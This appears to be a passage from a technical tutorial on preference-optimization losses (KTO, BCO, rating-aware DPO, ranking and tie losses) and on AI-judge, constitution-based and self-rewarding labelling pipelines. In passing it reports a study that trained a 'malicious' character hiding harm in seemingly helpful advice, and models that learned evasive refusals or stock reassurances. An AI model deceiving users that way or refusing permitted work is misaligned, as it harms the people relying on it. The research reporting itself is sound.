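The two-word result is weaker support than it seems, because the coverage explanation also predicts it. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage. Both tests concern summarisation with small models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against its rivals.

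There is also no puzzle when the labels come from outside the original dataset. PaLM 2-L had information that the stored human comparisons did not contain, and each result from a program that checks mathematics adds new information. In these settings, fresh answers let the policy learn about its current mistakes, which no fixed set of comparisons can list in advance.

### DPO in released models

By early 2025, as Swamy and colleagues observed, developers of the strongest models almost always trained them with online reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, and Alibaba's May 2025 report on its Qwen3 models describes stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but no DPO.

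DPO is still used as one stage of a longer pipeline. The Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes place it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are scores from programs that check the answer. The DPO stage can improve qualities such as tone and helpfulness that a program cannot easily check, and it gives reinforcement learning, which takes more compute, a better model to start from. Meta used a different order for Llama 4 in April 2025: light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then a short DPO stage to correct remaining problems with answer quality.

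## Labels that are not pairs: single verdicts, scores and rankings

The DPO training described so far uses preference pairs, but feedback often comes in other forms. For example, a user may click thumbs down on the only answer shown, or an AI judge may give an answer 7 out of 10. Turning this feedback into pairs requires finding a second answer for comparison or throwing away part of the feedback. Several changes to the loss avoid this.

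### A verdict on one answer

With a single answer, the partition function no longer cancels, so the loss needs some other standard of comparison. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses the policy's average answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge gambles. People measure an outcome $z$ from a reference point $z_0$, and losses weigh more than gains:

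$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

With these typical values, winning 100 dollars counts as about +58 and losing them as −129.

In KTO, the outcome is an answer's log-ratio, $\rho$, and the reference point is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. The exponent made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with a sigmoid, which also flattens out for large gains and losses. Separate weights for good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) answers replace the 2.25:

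$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x, y)\big], \qquad v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies to the answer. Suppose one user approves of summary B, and another rejects an answer to an unrelated question about tax. With beta at 0.1, $z_0$ at 1 and both weights at 1:

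| | Verdict | Log-ratio | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary B | good | +2 | σ(0.1) = 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Tax answer | bad | −3 | σ(0.4) = 0.599 | 0.401 |

Training raises the first log-ratio and lowers the second. The reference point discourages crude updates that shift the whole policy. If an update raises B's log-ratio from 2 to 4 but also raises $z_0$ from 1 to 3, B's loss stays at 0.475. Measuring $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy, so KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer and averaging the log-ratios. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero.

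KTO also gives surprising labels much less weight than DPO does. It weights the gradient for each answer in proportion to $\sigma(u)(1 - \sigma(u))$, where $u$ is the number inside the sigmoid. This peaks at 0.25 when $u$ is 0 and falls to 0.045 when $u$ is −3, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −3 a weight of 0.953. KTO therefore mostly ignores examples that the policy gets badly wrong, which helps if their labels are mistaken but hurts if they are correct and hard to learn.

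### How KTO compares with DPO

To train models with KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single verdicts, counting each chosen answer as good and each rejected one as bad. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and sometimes much better. When they trained Zephyr, a model based on Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback, its score on the GSM8K mathematics test rose from 39.0 to 40.0 with DPO and to 53.5 with KTO. KTO with only one answer from each pair still gave 50.0.

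They then discarded 90% of the good answers from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which left about one good answer for every ten bad ones. KTO still outperformed DPO. To compensate for the imbalance, they set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and $\lambda_U$ to 1, which gave the good answers about 1.3 times the total weight of the bad ones. They recommend keeping this ratio between 1 and 1.5, or lower when avoiding bad answers matters most, such as when preventing toxic text.

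According to Ethayarajh and colleagues' theory, KTO has an advantage when people disagree. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, 60% of people prefer A to B, and the reference model writes B nine times as often as A. With beta at 1, the best DPO policy still writes B six times as often as A, while the best KTO policy with equal weights always writes A. The KTO policy matches the majority preference but discards the reference model's behavior entirely. Ethayarajh and colleagues still expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent preferences.

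Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO improved the win rate on Anthropic's dialogue preferences only about half as much as DPO did. However, they used a learning rate of one in a million for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at five times that rate, so the comparison may understate what KTO can do. Researchers still build on KTO, as in *MR-Align* (2025), which uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

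### The same feedback as a classification problem

Binary classifier optimization (BCO), the alternative from Jung and colleagues, trains the implicit reward to tell good answers from bad ones. For one good and one bad answer, its basic loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\hat r(x, y_l)\big)$$

This is always larger than the DPO loss for the same two answers, so lowering it also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. With the implicit rewards of +0.2 and −0.3 from the healthy update to the summaries, it is 1.152, against 0.474 for DPO. Each term contains only one answer, so the two averages can be computed from separate sets of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

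Jung and colleagues tighten the upper bound by subtracting a shift $\delta$ from every implicit reward, where $\delta$ is halfway between the average reward for good answers and the average for bad ones. With this shift, BCO matched DPO on preference pairs. They do not discuss one drawback, which is that the shifted loss, like DPO's, cannot distinguish likelihood displacement from a healthy update. Its value is 1.152 both for the healthy update and for the one in which both summaries became less likely.

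The two piles also need to contain similar prompts. If a model writes well and codes badly, its thumbs-up data will consist mostly of writing prompts and its thumbs-down data mostly of coding prompts. Training could then confuse the topic with the quality of the answer. BCO uses a small classifier to estimate which pile a prompt came from, and multiplies each thumbs-down loss by

$$\frac{p(\text{up} \mid x)}{p(\text{down} \mid x)}$$

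A rejected answer gets a weight of 4 if its prompt has an 80% chance of coming from the thumbs-up pile, and 0.25 if the chance is 20%.

In a test with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, using both corrections modestly raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 12.2% with the basic loss to 16.2%. KTO failed to improve the same model on two of three datasets, though the learning rate may again not have suited it.

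### What a pair leaves out of a score

Suppose a judge rates two answers 9 and 8, and two answers to another prompt 9 and 2. DPO sees one chosen and one rejected answer in each case, and starts with the same loss for both. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, keep the difference by adding the rating to the RLHF objective as a second reward. The usual derivation then gives rating DPO (RDPO):

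$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, g\right)\right]$$

Here $m$ is DPO's margin and $g$ is the rating gap. A smaller $\beta_1$ puts more trust in the ratings. With both betas at 0.1, as in the main experiments:

| Ratings | DPO loss and weight at the start | RDPO loss and weight at the start | Margin at which RDPO's weight falls to 0.5 |
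|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 0.693 and 0.50 | 1.313 and 0.731 | 1 |
| 9 and 2 | 0.693 and 0.50 | 7.001 and 0.999 | 7 |

An earlier method called ODPO, which Liu and colleagues describe, likewise demands a larger margin for a larger gap. A second loss from Viano and colleagues, ML-RDPO, instead adds a squared error to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma(m) + \frac{(g - m)^2}{2V}\right]$$

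$V$ is the assumed variance of the error in the rating gap. In the main experiments it is 0.01, which makes the best margin for the first pair 1.003. At that setting the margin depends almost entirely on the rating, and the label has little effect. Pairs without ratings can still contribute through the first term, and ML-RDPO beat DPO even when only half the pairs had ratings.

Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) also has a finite target. It converts the rating gap into a probability of winning, 0.731 for a gap of 1 and 0.999 for a gap of 7, and trains the policy so that its implicit rewards give the same probability. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present RPO as a framework that also covers DPO, IPO, SimPO and a form of reinforcement learning. The framework lets them vary the objective, the number of answers per prompt and the source of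 the reward separately.

In theory, ratings help most when one answer is far better than the other. At a reward difference of 7, the worse answer wins about one comparison in 1,100, so a few labels cannot distinguish this difference from one of 4 or 10, whereas ratings give its size directly. Viano and colleagues prove that ML-RDPO's error bound grows only polynomially with the largest possible reward, while the known bounds for DPO grow exponentially. For RDPO, they prove a bound that depends on whichever is more accurate, the comparisons or the ratings. Choosing $\beta_1$ to achieve this requires knowing how wrong the ratings are, which developers rarely know. The proofs also assume that the network can represent the best policy.

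RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six comparisons across three models and two benchmarks, ML-RDPO in two, and RPO in one. The ratings came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the answers. Viano and colleagues then swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in 10% or 30% of pairs. With $\beta_1$ at 0.1, RDPO's performance barely fell, but with $\beta_1$ at 0.025 it fell quickly as the share of swapped scores grew.

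All these losses use only the gap between the two ratings, so they still treat ratings of 9 and 8 the same as ratings of 3 and 2. A model should probably imitate both answers in the first case and neither in the second.

### Several answers at once

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best answer, removes it, then picks the best of the rest. For $K$ answers ranked from best to worst, the DPO version is

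$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp \hat r(x, y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp \hat r(x, y_j)}\right]$$

Before training, the correct order of three answers has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the loss is 1.792. If the implicit rewards become 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, that probability rises to 0.457 × 0.622 = 0.284 and the loss falls to 1.258.

Full rankings are often unavailable or unreliable. The losses that Leng and colleagues compare need only a group of good answers $P$ and a group of bad ones $N$. The simplest, All-Pairs, averages the DPO loss over every combination:

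$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AP}} = -\frac{1}{|P||N|} \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{j \in N} \log \sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

where $u$ is the implicit reward. Every answer's gradient depends on the other answers' rewards, so a direct implementation keeps the intermediate results for the whole group in memory. With 16 long answers, this exceeded the capacity of an 80-gigabyte processor.

Leng and colleagues avoid this by first running the model without storing anything for the gradient. Suppose two good answers have implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1, and two bad ones −0.3 and 0.1. The derivatives of the loss with respect to these four numbers are −0.213, −0.250, 0.207 and 0.256. Training then treats the derivatives as constants and minimises

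$$-0.213\,u_1 - 0.250\,u_2 + 0.207\,u_3 + 0.256\,u_4$$

This has the same gradient as the original loss, but the model can process one answer at a time. Memory use therefore hardly grows with the size of the group, though every step needs an extra forward pass.

The benefit of groups depends on the pairs they replace:

| Average benchmark score | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
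| DPO, random good and bad answer | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best and worst answer | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Four group losses | 31.8–32.8 | 50.9–52.0 | 57.5–59.6 |

Groups beat random pairs on both Olmo models but not on Gemma. On the largest model, groups have almost no advantage over best-worst pairs, with the four group losses averaging 58.6. This fits Leng and colleagues' explanation that All-Pairs has the same average gradient as DPO on random pairs, but less noise from the choice of pair. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, most of the benefit came from groups of up to eight answers. When Qwen3-4B trained on its own mathematics solutions, the group losses scored 46.6 to 47.6, compared with 45.7 for single pairs.

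### Ties

Developers usually discard pairs whose answers are about equally good. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, keep them by replacing Bradley-Terry with older models that allow a draw. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a winner only if the difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad p(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m - \alpha)\,\sigma(-m - \alpha)$$

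With $e^\alpha = 3$, two equal answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 3, the better answer wins with probability 0.87 and ties with probability 0.11. Training on a tie therefore pushes the margin towards zero and keeps the policy's odds between the two answers close to the reference model's.

Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and on Reddit summaries. For translation, the tied pairs were the two candidates with the closest quality scores. Adding them to plain DPO, with the slightly better one marked as chosen, made the results worse. With ties included, the Rao-Kupper version and a similar one based on the Davidson model did about as well as DPO without ties, and they kept the policy closer to the reference model, as measured by KL divergence.

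### Matching the loss to the signal

| Signal | Natural form | Suitable losses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one answer | KTO, BCO | Good and bad verdicts come from different prompts |
| An edited draft | A pair, with the edit chosen | DPO | The two texts share most of their wording |
| Passed and failed tests | Verdicts on several answers to one prompt | Pairs, group losses | No contrast if every answer passes or fails |
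| Judge scores | A number for each answer | RDPO, ML-RDPO, RPO | The size of the gap may be wrong |

When a user edits a model's draft, DPO can use the original as the rejected response and the edited version as the preferred one. But if the user changed only one fact in a long draft, DPO would lower the probability of the rest of the draft just as hard. The edited text is also partly someone else's writing, so it is not fully on-policy. If the user accepts a draft unchanged, there is no pair, but the acceptance may serve as a single verdict for KTO or BCO.

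The experiments behind KTO and BCO provide little evidence about learning from ordinary use. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues converted preference datasets into single verdicts. One, SHP, infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, but their main comparisons mixed it with two others. For BCO, Jung and colleagues simulated user feedback by counting an UltraFeedback helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. This reproduces the mismatch between the prompts of liked and disliked answers, but the same careful judge rates every answer. Real users leave most answers unrated, and some give a correct answer a thumbs down because they dislike it. The Chatbot Arena votes in Ivison and colleagues' comparison came from real users, but they had visited the site to compare two answers.

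## Labels from another AI model and from written principles

Unlike real users, an AI judge can rate every answer in a dataset. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe this as the typical source of DPO data. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Collect prompts from public datasets and logs of real conversations.
2. Have several different models answer each prompt.
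3. Have an AI judge score or compare the answers.
4. Turn the scores into preference pairs.
5. Train a model on the pairs with DPO.

Developers assembled this pipeline between 2022 and 2024. The judging step came from work on reinforcement learning, before DPO existed.

### Asking a model which answer is better

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles in ordinary English and drew one at random for each pair of answers. A pretrained language model then judged the pair, given the conversation, the principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

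The label comes from the probabilities the judge gives to the two letters. If (A) has a probability of 0.12 and (B) 0.28, B's label is 0.28 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.7. These soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, it usually committed to one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 because the trained model otherwise gave more extreme answers.

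They used the labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, but soft labels also fit into DPO. If $p$ is the judge's probability that the first answer is better, and $u$ is that answer's implicit reward minus the other's, the loss for the pair becomes

$$-p \log \sigma(u) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-u)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(u) = p$, so a label of $p = 0.95$ sets a target of 2.94 for $u$, and a label of 0.6 sets a target of 0.41.

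Bai and colleagues combined the judge's 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human labels for both qualities, at the same level of helpfulness. However, the test favoured the AI labels because its crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained objection if both answers were equally harmless, while those who supplied the older human labels had rewarded evasive refusals.

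Too much training also made the model harsh and led it to add stock reassurances to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more even comparison. They took existing datasets of human preferences and had Google's PaLM 2-L label the same pairs again. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and used it to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model by reinforcement learning. People evaluated the results:

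| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. When the judge was the same size as the policy, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone.

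### From scores to preference pairs

These experiments covered a few narrow tasks. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) extended AI labelling to general conversation, with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that a family's style would appear in both good and bad answers.

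GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. It saw all four answers at once, followed a written standard for every score, and had to give reasons. For the post about the first date, the scores might look like this:

| | Follows instructions | Truthful | Honest | Helpful | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.50 |
| Summary A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Third summary | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
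| Fourth summary | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.50 |

Three students then compared 400 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and three chat benchmarks, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, slightly more than the students agreed with one another (55% to 58%). It agreed with their majority 68.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4 was weaker on reasoning questions. When an expert worked out the correct answers, they matched the students' verdicts more closely than GPT-4's.

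Cui and colleagues used the scores for a reward model and PPO. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues used them for DPO in *Zephyr* (2023). They took the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. In the example, B is always the chosen summary, and its lead over the rejected one ranges from 0.75 to 2 points. Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected answer at random, rather than always using the worst one, to make the pairs more varied and the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart.

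Zephyr is a version of Mistral 7B that was fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5 Turbo and then trained with DPO. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. Zephyr was still much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding.

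Tunstall and colleagues also measured what each stage contributed:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 |
| SFT | 6.64 |
| SFT, then imitation of the top-scored answers | 6.19 |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 |

Training the model to imitate the best answers made it worse, so the improvement depended on contrasting them with weaker ones. But GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the result, and Tunstall and colleagues name GPT-4's bias towards models trained on its outputs as a main limitation.

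### The Tulu 3 pipeline

In 2024, the Allen Institute expanded this design to 271,409 pairs for its 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, with GPT-4o as the judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's annotation at about $10,000, or roughly 4 cents per prompt.

*Tulu 3* also reports tests of individual steps. Adding answers from the model's own SFT version improved the average score, as did adding new prompts. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining the four existing answers to each prompt left the average about the same.

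The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The average score ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, reached 57.2.

A judge can rank four answers correctly even if all four are wrong. The Tulu 3 team produced more than 66,000 pairs for prompts with exact constraints, such as a required format, and then ran programs to check the chosen answers. Only about 26,000 satisfied the constraints. Training on only those pairs raised the score on an instruction-following test by 1 point but slightly lowered the average, so the final dataset kept unchecked pairs.

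About 20,000 other pairs required no judge. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and an answer to the easier prompt served as the rejected answer to the original prompt.

Some prompts are hardly worth labelling. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to estimate the probability $p$ that one answer beats another. The preference variance of a prompt is the average of $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ over all ordered pairs of answers. If a user asks whether the model is an AI assistant, the answers are nearly identical, so $p$ stays close to 0.5 and the variance is near zero. If two answers have rewards that differ by 3, $p$ is 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, and the variance is 0.20.

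A prompt with little variance under the policy's implicit rewards can provably produce only a small DPO gradient. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the whole dataset. A developer could therefore estimate the variance first and pay a judge to label only the prompts where it is highest.

### Answers written with the principles in view

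Written principles can also produce pairs without a judge. One model writes the chosen answer with the principles in its prompt, and a model that was not given them writes the rejected answer.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used this method to give models a character. They wrote 11 constitutions, each a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character, for instance, is not afraid to tease users gently. Other constitutions describe a loving assistant, an assistant that puts human flourishing above everything else, and a malicious assistant that hides harm in seemingly helpful advice.

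The researchers wrote a few prompts for each statement by hand, and Llama 3.3 70B generated more like them. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered the prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The student, a small Llama, Qwen or Gemma model, answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, with a small NLL term and an extra KL penalty for stability.

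The student then wrote 10,000 texts about its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on this material was meant to add details of the character that the constitution left out.

In each pair, one answer comes from GLM and the other from the student, so DPO can teach the student GLM's general style as well as its character. Using pairs in which GLM wrote both answers, one with the constitution and one without, would separate the two effects.

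To test the characters, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which. GLM read the answer and decided which trait the model had adopted. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, for each of about 150 traits. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as convergence on the same character, but the shared teacher could explain part of the increase.

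They also tried to make the models drop their characters. A classifier, trained to recognise the 11 characters from text, checked whether the answers still fitted. On average, the trained characters withstood instructions to stop role-playing better than characters created by a system prompt or by activation steering, which changes the network's internal state while it writes. In another test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer, and the trained model then had to continue when asked to say more. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which would be 1 if it recognised every character correctly:

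| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After DPO and the further stage | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO therefore gave the models a character, but the texts they wrote about themselves made it much more stable. This result is more convincing than those from tests judged by GLM, since GLM also wrote the chosen answers. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may make some of their tests circular, and recommend adding human raters and other judges.

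They also report that training did not reduce the models' general abilities, except with the malicious character. But their own results show that Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character and 47.4 with the loving one. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose from 59.5 to about 70 with both.

### How a judge's tastes enter the data

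If a judge model is biased towards long answers or bullet points, its labels reward them. The resulting imbalance in length can be small. In a judge-labelled dataset for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Curci and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs, and that the median difference across all pairs was 64 characters in favour of the chosen answer. In several datasets that used no judge and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen, the chosen answer was longer in more than 80% of pairs.

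But DPO can greatly exaggerate a small difference. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Afterward it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. This is an extreme case because the chosen answer had more headings in every pair, whereas a judge's bias is less consistent. Still, developers can't assume that a slight preference in the labels will remain slight in the model.

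Rankings also change with the judge. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and three people judge the same 266 comparisons between their PPO model and other models, using the majority vote of the three people. The PPO model's average win rate was 67% according to GPT-4, 76% according to Claude and 64% according to the people. On UltraChat, one of the three benchmarks, its win rate was 74% according to Claude and 46% according to the people.

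This instability is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical results of the five judges in the Tulu 3 experiment. A likely explanation is that training averages over thousands of pairs, so random disagreements between judges largely cancel out. Averaging does not remove biases that the judges share, and all five came from OpenAI or Meta.

Most of the countermeasures change how the judge works. Lee and colleagues averaged its preferences over both orders of each pair, as in the online DPO experiments, and found that small judges were especially prone to position bias. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using one principle for every label. UltraFeedback's separate scores and written standards serve the same purpose. Length-normalised DPO changes the loss instead and cannot correct a judge's preference for bold headings.

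### Preference leakage

A judge model's preferences are harder to detect if the same model, or a related one, also evaluates the trained model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this overlap inflates scores. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small student model was trained to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

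For each student, let $W_{\text{own}}$ be its win rate according to the model that taught it, and $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate according to the rival student's teacher. The leakage is

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

and the leakage score averages this over the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%.

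The score depends on how closely the judge is related to the source of the training data. For Mistral 7B students, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the two sources:

| Relation between data source and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students learned by imitation. When GPT-4o and Gemini instead chose between pairs of answers for DPO, the same model's score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. A label carries much less of a model's style than a full answer does. The leakage could be larger for Zephyr, because GPT-4 wrote some of the UltraFeedback answers as well as scoring them.

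For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero even with imitation. The score measures only how far two judges diverge, so it cannot detect a bias they share, and a result near zero does not prove that the models judged fairly.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. Style and formatting accounted for much of the effect. In a follow-up test with a newer Gemini model as a judge, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 17.5%. It fell to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, to 9.8% after it removed their formatting, and to 11.2% after it changed only their wording.

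Li and colleagues then tried to reduce the judge's bias. They collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student than its rival. The difference was 17.8 points. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced it to 15.6, while a warning in the prompt and paraphrased answers did not help. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. A developer can avoid much of the problem by grading with a model from another family, but this does not remove biases that most models share.

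### What people still decide

Lee and colleagues found that people liked models trained on AI labels as much as models trained on human labels, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. They conclude that AI feedback is a viable alternative to RLHF that does not depend on human annotation. Their results support this for the training labels, but they used human labels to choose the prompt for the judge, PaLM 2. For each task, they tested different prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 examples with known human preferences, then used the one whose judgments best matched those preferences.

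Written principles concentrate human influence in a few sentences. In Constitutional AI, each of the 16 principles determined about 11,400 labels on average. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen the principles ad hoc and thought a wider group should develop them in future. The pipeline sets no limits on what the principles can be. Maiya and colleagues trained the malicious character with the same procedure as the loving one.

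Human labellers also follow a developer's instructions rather than simply expressing their own values, and Bai and colleagues partly blamed the wording of their earlier instructions for the evasive refusals. The more important difference between human and AI labels is in their errors. Forty contractors make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in a large dataset, whereas a single AI judge can make the same mistake thousands of times, and collecting more of its labels won't remove it.

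Human comparisons are most valuable for checking an AI judge, which takes far fewer of them than labelling a whole dataset. Cui and colleagues used 400 pairs for this. Such checks require a clear record of who made the labels, which is easily lost. For example, Guo and colleagues' study of preference variance describes UltraFeedback's original labels as human annotations, although they came from GPT-4.

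## Labels from the model being trained

The AI judges in the previous section were mostly separate from the model being trained, but a model can also label its own answers. The labels can come from scores the model gives its answers, from how much an earlier DPO run changed the answers' probabilities, or from how many of the model's samples reach the same result.

### A model that scores its own answers

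Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had an earlier version of the model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept only the judgments that matched the human ranking.

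Each round takes the current model and a set of new prompts, and returns an improved model:

1. **Write.** The model writes four answers to each prompt.
2. **Score.** The same model gives each answer up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the scores are averaged to reduce noise.
3. **Pair.** The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. Ties are dropped.
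4. **Train.** DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the result starts the next round.

| | New pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one DPO round | 3,964 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two DPO rounds | 6,942 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The last column shows that the model also became a slightly better judge, although the new pairs contained no examples of judging. But most of its judging skill came from the human-ranked examples, which had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-labelling added only three points. The wording of the scoring instructions mattered far more. An early version of the model agreed with human rankings only 26.6% of the time when the instructions used a different five-point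 scale.

These win rates are not corrected for answer length, which more than doubled, so the model may have improved less than the table suggests. However, Yuan and colleagues themselves preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. The model improved little at mathematics and logic, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two DPO rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

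### Training the judge as well

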